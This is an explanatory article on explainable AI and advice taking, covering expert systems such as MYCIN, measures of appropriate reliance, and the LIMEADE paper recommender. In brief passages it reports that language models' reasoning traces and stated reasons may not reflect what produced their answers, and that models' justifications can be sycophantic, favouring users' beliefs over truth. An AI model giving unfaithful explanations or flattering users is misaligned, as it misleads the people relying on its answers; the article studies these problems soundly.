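# Explaining, Recommending and Taking Advice: Trade-offs in AI Systems Built for Users

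## What it means for a system to explain, to recommend and to take advice

Many AI systems help people decide things such as which antibiotic to prescribe, which road to take or which research paper to read next. Their designers usually want the system to give reasons as well as a right answer, and they want the person to be able to correct it. Research on giving reasons is called explainable AI, while research on correction goes by names such as advice taking and interactive machine learning. The two fields overlap because a person who cannot see why a system went wrong has trouble telling it what to change.

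A driver asks a navigation assistant for the way to a hospital appointment. The assistant recommends the coast road. A recommendation is what the system tells a person to believe, choose or do. The assistant then explains that an accident has blocked a lane of the motorway. An explanation is information about why the system gave this output, or why the driver should believe it. The driver replies that the van is three metres tall and that the assistant should avoid low bridges. This reply is user advice, which is a correction, preference or instruction that a person gives the system to change its later behaviour. A system is advisable if it can take user advice in terms the user understands and change accordingly. This assistant is advisable if its next two routes avoid low bridges.

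Advice therefore runs in two directions, and the literature often uses the same word for both. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) describes a single interface through which the system gives explanations and the user gives advice, both in words or symbols the user already understands. Without this shared vocabulary, they would have to trade raw examples. The driver could teach the assistant about the van by rejecting one route after another until a pattern emerged, but it is much quicker to say "no low bridges".

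Reliability is separate from all of these. A system is reliable when it is consistently right on the cases its users bring. An assistant is not reliable, however good its average, if it finds the fastest road for one driver and sends the next a slower way in identical traffic. Nor is it reliable if its makers tested it only on cars and half its users drive vans. Explaining a recommendation to take the coast road does not make the road faster. The explanation can change only what the driver does with the recommendation, which researchers measure as reliance.

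### Two purposes of explanation

The blocked lane could be a reason for the recommendation in two senses. It might be what led the program to recommend the coast road, if the program read about the accident in a traffic feed and raised its time estimate for the motorway until the coast road looked faster. Or it might simply be a good reason for the driver to take the coast road, whatever the program did. Suppose the program never read the traffic feed and picked the coast road because most drivers with that destination had taken it before. The blocked lane is still a good reason to avoid the motorway, but a driver who now expects the assistant to react to tomorrow's accidents is mistaken about how it works.

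An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Plausibility can be dangerous because, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it, a plausible explanation convinces people of the model's prediction whether or not the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person reach some goal, such as a more accurate decision.

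The grounds for a belief are usually called its justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. Writers disagree about how much a justification is worth on its own. *Justifiability and AI* borrows a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which actually moved an agent, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. It concludes that a justifiable model can deserve trust even if its workings remain obscure. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, by contrast, describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may then be the worst outcome.

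The kind of explanation people need depends largely on what they mean to do with it. A driver who can glance at a traffic map needs only the grounds for the system's output. A judge who has to find out whether a score rests on something improper needs the process that produced it, because good grounds composed afterwards would hide the improper basis. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* argues that people who are the subject of a decision may need both, since they have to understand the outcome and be able to challenge it.

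Some justifications offer no grounds that users can check. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a program that justifies itself by citing input from "the best physicians in the country". This may lead users to accept the program without helping them understand its strengths and weaknesses.

### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

A faithful explanation is easy to give for some models and very hard for others. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can see how each input affects the output, as with a score that adds two points for age over 65 and three for low blood pressure. A person cannot do this with an opaque model, either because its design is unknown or because it has too many parameters and nonlinearities for a human to understand, as *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) defines the term. A large neural network is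 opaque in this second sense even when its owner publishes all its parameters.

For opaque models, people rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method, or a further request to the model, produces after the output. They come in several forms:

- Feature weights are a list of inputs, each with a number for how much it counted. The LIME method gets them by running the opaque model on many altered copies of one case and fitting a simple model that gives nearly the same outputs in that neighbourhood; Shapley methods average what each input adds across many combinations of the others.
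- A heatmap shows such weights as colour over the regions of an image or the words of a text.
- Generated text is an explanation in ordinary sentences, which the model itself or a second model writes.

All of these explanations are approximate. Sun points out that weights on single words miss cases where two words matter only together, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it. Generated text has a worse problem, because a generator trained on explanations written by people learns what such explanations look like, but nothing in that training requires its sentences to reflect the computation they describe.

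### From the advice taker to the chatbot

Researchers have wanted programs that take advice since the early years of AI. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed an "advice taker" that would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them. Its behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it", and the person making the statements would need hardly any knowledge of the program. McCarthy argued that statements of fact depend much less on what came before them than the commands that make up most ordinary programming, so an instructor can add facts as afterthoughts. He also held that a program can learn only what it is capable of being told. McCarthy and Minsky planned to program the advice taker in the language that became Lisp.

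Expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, came closer to the idea in the 1970s. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, gained its explanations almost by accident. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a debugging command that displayed the current rule in Lisp, and the group realised that physicians would find an English version useful. Randall Davis then turned the command into two, WHY and HOW.

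Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program shows the rule it is trying to apply. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8, on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN shows the rule one goal higher. If the physician types HOW and the number of a condition, it shows what established that condition. For the gram stain, it responds "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered earlier.

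These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since the text on the screen was a translation of the rule in use. They were weaker as grounds for belief, because MYCIN contained no account of the medical mechanism that made a rule true. A student who did not already know the medicine got little from reading the rule. Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) used background knowledge to justify its recommendations, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* credits it as one of the first programs to separate explanation from justification.

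Legible rules also let people correct a system. Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* describes TEIRESIAS, a program that let a medical expert repair MYCIN without a programmer. In the worked example, MYCIN names the wrong bacterium because Davis had deliberately deleted a rule. TEIRESIAS displays the rule behind the error. The expert accepts that rule but objects that one of its conditions, that the organism's category is unknown, should have failed. No rule had supplied the category, so the expert types in a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS misreads it, prints its interpretation, accepts the expert's edits, and can then check whether the new rule fixes the original mistake. This is advice taking, but it requires more of the adviser than McCarthy had hoped, because the expert had to understand rules, certainty factors and how the program worked backwards from its goals.

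In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe had 146 physicians rate fifteen possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, among the demands they thought unimportant. Eighty-five of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, but the subgroups did not differ on these demands as they did in their expectations. The survey measured what physicians said they wanted, not what they do with an explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

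Hand-written rules later lost ground to models that learn their own internal representations from data. Kambhampati and colleagues grant that these models often perform better, but call them inscrutable. The models also departed from McCarthy's order, in which a program must be able to be told something before it can learn it. Networks learned much from examples that nobody could have told them, yet most could not take advice given in a plain sentence.

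Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) observe in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that older explanation methods served narrow systems that were reliable at their task but could not communicate in the user's language. Language models can, and they explain any answer fluently, but with no guarantee that the answer is right or the explanation faithful. Many also write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and readers tend to take this for a record of how the model reached that answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that the trace need not be such a record, and the large commercial developers mostly show users a summary of it anyway. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) starts from findings that models' stated reasons sometimes systematically fail to describe what determined their decisions, and examines whether training can make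 those reasons faithful. Users can now give advice as easily as McCarthy wanted, by typing a correction, but their corrections may be wrong.

### Four tensions

Reliability, explanation and advice taking may conflict in at least four places. Each conflict is a hypothesis that may or may not hold for a given system.

If there is a trade-off between accuracy and readability, replacing an opaque model with one that a person can read makes the recommendations worse. Lee and colleagues remark that opaque models "often provide the highest performance", and Kambhampati and colleagues say much the same of learned representations, but both papers use the claim as a premise for other work. Testing it means training both kinds of model on the same data and comparing them on the same cases. The result could easily differ between a table of twenty measurements per patient and a million photographs.

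The most faithful explanation of a system's choice may not be the most useful one for deciding what to do. When a navigation system chooses the coast road, the factor that weighed most may be the departure time, which the driver can no longer change. A setting that excludes toll roads may have weighed little, yet be the one factor worth knowing about because the driver can change it. Lee and colleagues found this conflict in a paper recommender and called it the explanation-action tradeoff. It should disappear when the person can change the factors that weighed most.

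**Persuasion against error detection.** A good explanation should make right answers easier to accept and wrong ones easier to catch. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) use "verifiability" to mean how well an explanation lets a reader judge whether the answer is right. Among the seven language models they compared on five sets of questions, the most accurate tended to rank among the lowest on verifiability. They also followed one small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training on school arithmetic problems. At one stage, raters who read the model's explanations caught 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted when shown the answer alone. After a further stage, which trains the model towards responses people prefer, they caught only 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that smoother writing removes the cues that reveal a mistake. The raters were language models,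 whose verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 students. Strong models may also err mainly on hard questions, where anyone would struggle to spot the mistake, and the measure adjusts for difficulty only by sorting cases into easy and hard.

**Openness to correction versus steadiness.** A system should not route a driver across a closed bridge just because the driver insists it is open. TEIRESIAS could accept corrections because they came from a medical expert and it tested each new rule against the case that had gone wrong. A chat assistant takes corrections from anyone and often has nothing to test them against. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that models' justifications can be sycophantic, favouring what the user already believes over what is true. This is reason to worry that a model open to correction will accept bad corrections, but it does not prove that it must. The driver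 is an authority on the height of the van but not on the state of the bridge. A system that could tell preferences from claims of fact might accept the preferences and check the claims.

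## How studies measure whether an explained recommendation helps

Most of these conflicts depend on what people do with a recommendation, which researchers study through experiments. In a typical experiment, a few hundred people recruited online each make one or two dozen small decisions with help from an AI system. Some see only the recommendations, while others also see explanations. The results depend heavily on when the recommendation appears and what the researchers measure.

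### Deciding before or after the recommendation

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews. Each participant read a review, called it fake or genuine, and rated their confidence. They then saw the program's prediction and could keep or change their answer. Half also saw coloured highlights, computed with LIME, on the words that had counted most towards the prediction. This is a sequential design. In a concurrent design, participants would have seen the review and the prediction together and answered once.

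The sequential design comes from psychologists who study human advisers and call it the judge-advisor system. Their term "advice", which some of the measures below also use, means what this literature calls the system's recommendation. Some recent studies add a check that people have read the explanation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to pick out the features that the explanation highlighted before giving a final answer.

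If someone in a concurrent study calls a review fake and the program does too, researchers cannot tell from that one answer whether the program changed the person's mind or the person already thought so. A control group working without the program would show the program's average effect, but not which answers it changed. A sequential study records each person's answer before they see the program's, so researchers can see which answers changed.

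Asking for a first answer can also change the second one. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the two designs on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The radiologists who had to answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised a provisional diagnosis when the AI disagreed with it, possibly because reopening a finished case takes effort and people dislike reversing themselves. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion on those disagreements.

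The study by Fogliato and colleagues had only nineteen radiologists, and its X-rays over-represented cases on which experts had disagreed. The earlier experiments they review, which used lay participants, had mixed results. One found that deciding first reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, and another found no difference. Still, a sequential study may well understate how much an explanation would sway people who see it immediately. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prefer the concurrent design partly for this reason, and partly because people in many workplaces are never asked for an unaided decision.

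### What researchers count

The simplest measures ignore who was right:

- The agreement rate is the share of all final decisions that match the recommendation.
- The switch rate covers only the cases where the first answer differed from the recommendation. It is the share of them in which the person moved to the recommendation.
- Weight of advice does the same job for numerical estimates. It divides the distance the person moved by the distance they could have moved: (final − first) / (recommendation − first).

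A driver who expects a journey to take 20 minutes, sees the assistant's estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has a weight of advice of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts averaged 0.51, moving about halfway towards the recommendation, and it influenced them more under time pressure. The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the recommendation, so the study dropped those cases. None of these three measures shows whether a change of mind was sensible.

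Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Researchers usually report over-reliance as a share of the wrong recommendations and under-reliance as a share of the right ones, but definitions vary. Suppose someone believes a fake review is genuine, the program wrongly agrees, and they keep their answer. Many studies would count this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues would not, because they reserve the word for people who gave up a right answer. Schoeffer and colleagues compare totals, so a person who follows eight out of ten recommendations over-relies if only seven are right. Anyone comparing rates of over-reliance between papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

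Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case where the first answer and the recommendation coincide. If the person and the program both thought the review fake, nobody can tell which of them the person relied on, a limit that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. When a question has only two possible answers, one side of every remaining disagreement must be right, which gives two measures:

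- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases corrected, out of those where the person began wrong and the system was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases held, out of those where the person began right and the system was wrong.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would have taken every useful correction and resisted every harmful one. That is not a realistic expectation, because some of a system's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn. The exclusion also removes much of the data. With 16 reviews per participant, perhaps eight remain to score, divided between the two kinds.

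### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, each group has 60 disagreements between a person and the system. In 40 of them the person began wrong and the system was right, and in the other 20 the person began right and the system was wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected (of 40) | 24 | 32 |
| Right first answers held (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
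| Relative AI reliance | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Correct final decisions (of 60) | 36 | 40 |

The explanations made people switch more often, but no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Without explanations, they switched to 60% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they switched to 80% and 60%, so the gap stayed at 20 points. People who saw explanations also gave up 12 right answers, against 8 in the other group. If a paper reported only the last row, readers would conclude that explanations helped, but a participant who switched every time without reading anything would also have finished with 40 correct decisions.

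The gain depends on the mix of cases. With 20 cases of useful correction and 40 of harmful persuasion, the same rates would have given 36 correct decisions without explanations and 32 with them.

Something similar happens with real participants. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that include examples. Relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with them than with explanations based on features alone, and relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. Because the ranges are wide and the two comparisons have different baselines, the study is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size.

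The results were better for the hotel reviews. Highlighting words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance fell only from 71.9% to 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people cannot just have been following the program more often, because relative self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. This is reasonable, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall in relative self-reliance of about ten points to a rise of about five. Neither group became significantly more accurate than it was unaided. Reliance was therefore not yet appropriate by the paper's standard, which is that the person and the system together should beat either one alone.

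### How accuracy depends on reliance

The trade in the worked example follows from a short identity. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *g* the share of its right recommendations that the person agrees with, and *r* the share of its wrong ones from which the person recovers by reaching the right answer. Out of 100 recommendations, 100*a* are right, and the person ends up right on a fraction *g* of those. The other 100(1 − *a*) are wrong, and the person ends up right on a fraction *r* of those. There is no other way to finish with a right answer, so:

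accuracy = *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overriding. Under-reliance is 1 − *g*. With two possible answers, over-reliance is 1 − *r*, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. With more than two, this may not hold, because a person can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose another wrong answer.

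Very different behaviour can therefore produce the same accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a system that is right on seven recommendations out of ten, and two kinds of explanation that each lead people to make six correct decisions out of ten. With one kind, people follow three correct recommendations and reject the other seven, including all three mistakes, so they need to accept more of the correct ones. With the other kind, people follow nine recommendations, including all three mistakes, and reject one that is correct.

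The identity also shows when persuasion alone raises accuracy. Suppose an explanation makes people more likely to follow a recommendation by the same amount *d*, whether or not the recommendation is right. Then *g* rises by *d*, *r* falls by *d*, and accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1) × *d*, which is positive for any system that is right more than half the time. If the system is 90% accurate, a rise of ten percentage points in compliance raises accuracy by eight points, even though people are no better at spotting mistakes.

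*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they affected people's willingness to follow the system about equally on right and wrong recommendations, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped anyone tell the two apart. People correctly overrode wrong recommendations 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

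If a program is right exactly half the time, explanations that make people equally more likely to follow its right and wrong advice don't improve their overall accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues' program was right on 86% of reviews in general, but they chose test reviews so that it was right on half. This made their experiment a stricter test of whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, but it also meant that participants received much worse advice than the program normally gives.

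Finally, the identity gives a minimum condition for keeping a person in the loop. The person improves on the system only if (1 − *a*) × *r* exceeds *a* × (1 − *g*), meaning that the errors they fix outnumber the right recommendations they reject. If a system is 90% accurate, a person who rejects 5% of its right recommendations has to recover from more than 45% of its wrong ones. This becomes very hard as systems get better, even though the remaining errors may be the ones that matter most.

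*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. It measures separately what people lose by following the system too often or too rarely and what they lose by failing to tell cases apart. In its worked example, the explanations changed only how often people followed the system. The false trust rate and the balanced verifiability score, two measures for language models' answers, also depend on separating right answers from wrong ones.

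### Twenty-two studies and mixed results

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched two databases for peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They found 729 papers and kept 22. Even these do not agree on what appropriate reliance is:

- Ten take the traditional view, which looks at whether people end up following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, whatever they thought beforehand.
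- Ten take the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, with its two relative measures.
- Two take the "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Unlike Schemmer and colleagues, it also classifies the cases where the person and the system agreed from the start.

Twenty of the 22 papers used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one. These counts overlap because some papers contain several experiments. Twenty relied on novices, mostly crowd workers, doing tasks such as classifying birds, solving mazes or planning trips. Seven used a simulated AI system. Half of the papers acknowledge that lay participants and unfamiliar tasks limit their conclusions. A crowd worker with only a few cents at stake when judging a hotel review has little reason to study an explanation closely, and a doctor may have strong habits that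 crowd workers don't share.

The interventions had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no effect in six. The positive results came from second opinions and from cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept a recommendation. The studies that found no effect included ones that showed people examples, feature weights or the system's uncertainty.

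These counts are only a rough guide. The negative group includes task difficulty and a poor first impression of the system, which no designer would choose as an aid. "No effect" may include some cases like the worked example, where two real changes occur in opposite directions. Raees and Papangelis add that nearly all this work concerns questions with one fixed right answer, usually in a single session. The work therefore offers little direct evidence about chatbots, whose answers can be partly right and whose users come back every day.

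### Ratings of trust and understanding

Questionnaires are much easier to use than counting decisions, and 20 of the 22 studies also used them. But they measure trust, an attitude that can differ from the act of relying on advice. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still take the advice because it looks like the best option available. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

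Sun asked participants how willing they were to rely on a system and compared their answers with their behaviour. The ratings correlated moderately with following its recommendations (0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation, but accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often people used its explanations. In the hotel study, relative AI reliance rose by nine points with highlights, but average trust barely changed (4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them), so the effect would not have been visible from the questionnaire alone.

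*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) collects similar mismatches from earlier work. In one study, explanations improved people's understanding but did not change their reliance. In another, radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as AI advice, but relied on it just as much. People can also misjudge their own experience. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately felt that it sped them up more than those who saw it later did, although both groups took about the same time.

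Even a rating that perfectly predicted whether people follow a recommendation would be a poor measure of whether it helps them, because people follow wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Ratings are still the natural way to learn whether people find a tool tiring or would choose to use it again.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers now give the same tasks to language models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 models on adapted versions of five published studies to see whether the models ranked the types of explanation as people had. It compares rankings rather than raw scores because models and people can give different scores but still agree on which explanation is better. On a scale from −1 (the reverse of the human ranking) to 1 (the same ranking), the models averaged 0.65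 overall and 0.67 on the reliance study.

The reliance figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. That study had only three conditions: no AI, a recommendation with highlighted features, and a recommendation with similar past cases. Half of all possible orderings of three conditions correlate positively with the human order. Four of the models reproduced that order exactly, and nine swapped one neighbouring pair. In a second, text-based version of the task, the models did so well unaided that an explanation could improve their performance only slightly.

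Kenny and colleagues, too, compared accuracy. A model could match the human ranking on accuracy and still abandon right answers far more or less often than people do, which relative self-reliance is meant to measure. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to complement user tests, for instance to decide which explanations are worth trying on people.

Some studies test explanations on language models instead of people. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as stand-ins for non-expert readers of a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. The models made 2,730 judgments across five tasks, such as guessing how far off a forecast was. Fluent written explanations did not improve accuracy on any task. On the guessing task, the models were 41.7% accurate when they had the forecast's data and performance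 figures, and 39.2% accurate when they also had an explanation of them. A control with uninformative text suggested that the mere presence of text raised the models' confidence. When the inputs were abnormal, explanations made the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts.

These results all fit what experiments with people have found about over-reliance. But the same two models wrote and judged the explanations, and Lukassen and colleagues did not run the five tasks with human readers. The results are good evidence of how these models respond to explanations, but it is still a hypothesis that householders would respond the same way.

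## A paper recommender that users correct through its explanations

Participants in most reliance experiments can accept or reject a recommendation, but nothing they do changes the next one. Semantic Sanity, a public website that recommends new computer science papers, shows the terms behind each recommendation and lets users ask for less of any term they dislike. Lee and colleagues built the site to test LIMEADE, their method for updating an opaque model based on user advice. There is no objective standard for which papers a person should read, so users have to judge whether their advice improved the recommendations.

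### From a click on a word to a new model

A user starts a feed by searching for a topic or choosing a category, then rates a handful of papers. A neural network has already turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The network was trained to give each paper an embedding close to those of the papers it cites. For each feed, the site trains a classifier on these embeddings to separate the papers the user liked from the ones the user disliked and from a random selection of others. No single number in an embedding means anything to a reader, so nobody could find a setting for "fairness" in the classifier.

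The site explains its choices with a second, linear model that imitates the first one using words. It gives a weight to each of 20,000 common words and two-word phrases. A term's contribution to a paper's score is its weight multiplied by its TF-IDF value, which is high when the term is frequent in that paper and rare in the rest. The site shows four terms with large contributions beside each paper. LIME would have fitted a separate imitation around every paper, but this was too slow for a live page, so the site uses one for the whole feed. The four terms therefore reflect the first model's choices only as accurately as the linear model imitates it.

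Each term has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. Suppose a user clicks the thumbs-up beside "fairness". The neural recommender has no weight for that word that the site could raise, as people can when they directly edit a linear model over words. LIMEADE therefore turns the advice into a training example, which any model that learns from examples can use. It finds the 100 papers in which "fairness" is most prominent, averages their embeddings and adds the result to the user's history as if it were a paper the user had liked. A thumbs-down would add it as a disliked paper. Lee and colleagues call this invented paper a pseudo-example. The site then retrains the classifier, which changes the feed.

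Marking a term gives a reason for wanting a paper, while rating the whole paper shows only that the user wants it. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) lists correcting explanations among the less common ways for people to instruct an AI system.

A pseudo-example only approximates what the user meant. The average of 100 fairness papers also reflects whatever else those papers have in common. Words can also have several senses, as with "BERT", which is a language model in computer science and a gene in biology. LIMEADE's general form deals with this by giving more weight to pseudo-examples that resemble the paper the user was looking at. Semantic Sanity takes its 100 papers from the whole collection, which is less risky when all of them are about computer science.

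### The explanation-action tradeoff

The site uses the same four terms to explain a paper and to collect advice, but the best terms for one purpose are not the best for the other. The most faithful explanation shows the four terms with the largest contributions, which Lee and colleagues call the greedy approach. This caused a problem for early users. After a user approves "fairness", papers about fairness rise in the feed, and the retrained model relies more heavily on that word and others that often appear with it. Those words then fill the explanations of most papers on the page. The user has already approved them, so there is little left to click. Someone who wants papers on fairness but is tired of those about hiring may never see "hiring" among the terms.

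The site therefore draws terms at random, favouring the influential ones. The chance of drawing a term is proportional to the size of its contribution raised to a power, γ. If three terms have contributions of 3, 2 and 1, raising these to the power γ = 4 gives 81, 16 and 1. These add up to 98, so the chances on the first draw are 81/98, 16/98 and 1/98.

| Contribution | γ = 1 | γ = 4 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
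| 3 | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 1% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues chose γ = 4. The strongest term still appears most of the time, but with four draws per paper and many papers on a page, weaker terms also appear somewhere on the page. The site also removes words with the same stem, so "fair" and "fairness" do not take two of the four places.

To measure the effect of sampling, Lee and colleagues analyzed the logs of 300 users' feeds. For each feed, they counted the terms the user had marked and the different terms shown beside the top eight papers, which have room for 32 in total. They then worked out which terms the greedy approach would have shown. It would have shown fewer different terms, and the number fell as users gave more advice, while under sampling it stayed roughly constant. The analysis probably understates the crowding, because these users had formed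 their feeds by marking sampled terms. It shows that sampling kept more terms available to click, but not that clicking them led to better papers.

Recommender systems face a similar choice when selecting items, since showing an unfamiliar one is risky but may reveal a new taste. If it does, the system shows more items like it. An explanation of this kind, however, is not worth repeating once it succeeds, because a user who has marked "hiring" gains nothing from being asked again.

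### Sound explanations and complete ones

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, separate two aspects of an explanation's faithfulness. An explanation is sound to the extent that each thing in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. Sampling keeps an explanation sound, because every term shown did contribute to the linear model's score. It makes the explanation of any one paper less complete, because a weaker reason replaces a stronger one. Across a whole page, however, it makes the explanations more complete, because eight papers with varied terms reveal more of the model than eight papers with the same four words.

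Kulesza and colleagues tested soundness and completeness on 17 people without a computing background, who listened to songs a program had picked for them. The program found 15 listeners with similar tastes, took artists from their listening histories and had 100 decision trees vote on the songs. The soundest explanations showed some of the actual trees, and the least sound replaced them with a rule about a single feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations showed all 15 listeners instead of five and added the program's certainty and a flowchart of the process.

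People who received explanations that were both sound and complete earned three of the four best scores for understanding the program. Those who received sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores. People whose explanations were complete but unsound understood the program fairly well and felt that the reading had been worth the effort, but they also gave the three lowest trust ratings. One of them could not see why the explanation kept mentioning loudness. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that a designer who has to simplify should give up soundness before completeness. With only four or five people in each group, these results are only suggestive.

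The study did not test whether people who understood the program better also gave it better corrections. An earlier study by the same group found that people who understood a recommender better also controlled it better, but a human instructor had explained that one to them. Every participant in the later study believed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs. A user who believes this will give advice the system cannot act on.

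If the tradeoff comes from using four words for two purposes, a separate place for advice should ease it. Radensky, Downey and colleagues, in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, gave Semantic Sanity a sidebar with the 80 most important terms for the whole feed, which users could turn up or down. In a study of 30 researchers, those who had both the sidebar and terms for each paper wanted the paper's terms to be less varied and limited to the strongest ones. This fits the idea, but the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants with both kinds of explanation also felt better able to say how the feed should change. That result also lost significance after correction, and a separate controlled study of 30 researchers did not confirm it.

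### More control without a measurably better feed

Lee and colleagues asked 21 people who read computer science papers to choose a topic and build two feeds on it, one on a version of the site with LIMEADE and one on a version where they could only rate whole papers. Both feeds started from the same three papers, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. All 21 felt more in control with LIMEADE, 17 trusted it more, and 18 were more confident that it was not missing relevant papers. Participants' average overall rating was 3.85 out of 5 with LIMEADE and 3.38 without it.

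The participants then rated the top 20 recommendations from each feed without knowing which version produced them. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the averages slightly favoured the version without LIMEADE. A study of 21 people could easily miss a modest improvement. The implementation also had faults that better engineering might fix. Ten participants complained about the quality of the terms, and four said a single click on a term changed the feed too much, so Lee and colleagues later reduced the effect of a click. Still, the study found no improvement in the recommendations that would justify the gain in trust.

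The study also does not show which part of LIMEADE people liked, because the comparison version had neither explanations nor term buttons, and no group saw explanations that they could not act on. Lee and colleagues tried to find out afterwards by checking who had used the buttons. Participants who trusted LIMEADE more had marked 5.4 more terms, on average, than those who trusted the other version more. They take this as a sign that explanations alone did not produce the preference. But only four people trusted the other version more, and people who like a feature for any reason tend to use it more. The more persuasive evidence is one participant's comment that the explanations would have been "really really annoying" without the buttons.

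A simulation on the site's logs was more favourable to LIMEADE. Lee and colleagues took 30 feeds whose owners had marked at least one term and checked how well the recommender ranked papers those owners had rated. A perfect ranking would score 1 on their measure.

| Rated papers used for training | Ratings only | Ratings and marked terms | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.884 | 0.899 | 0.015 |
| Five | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.009 |
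| Ten | 0.908 | 0.913 | 0.005 |

The gain is small, shrinks as ratings accumulate, and is significant only when the three rows are pooled. The owners had marked 4.4 terms on average. Adding those marks to two rated papers helped about as much as rating three more papers, and adding them to five helped about as much as rating five more. So marking a term helped roughly as much as rating a paper. Marking terms may still save effort, since judging a word is quicker than reading an abstract. In everyday use, though, people marked only 1,320 terms but rated 21,713 papers, partly because the site had no term buttons for its first five months.

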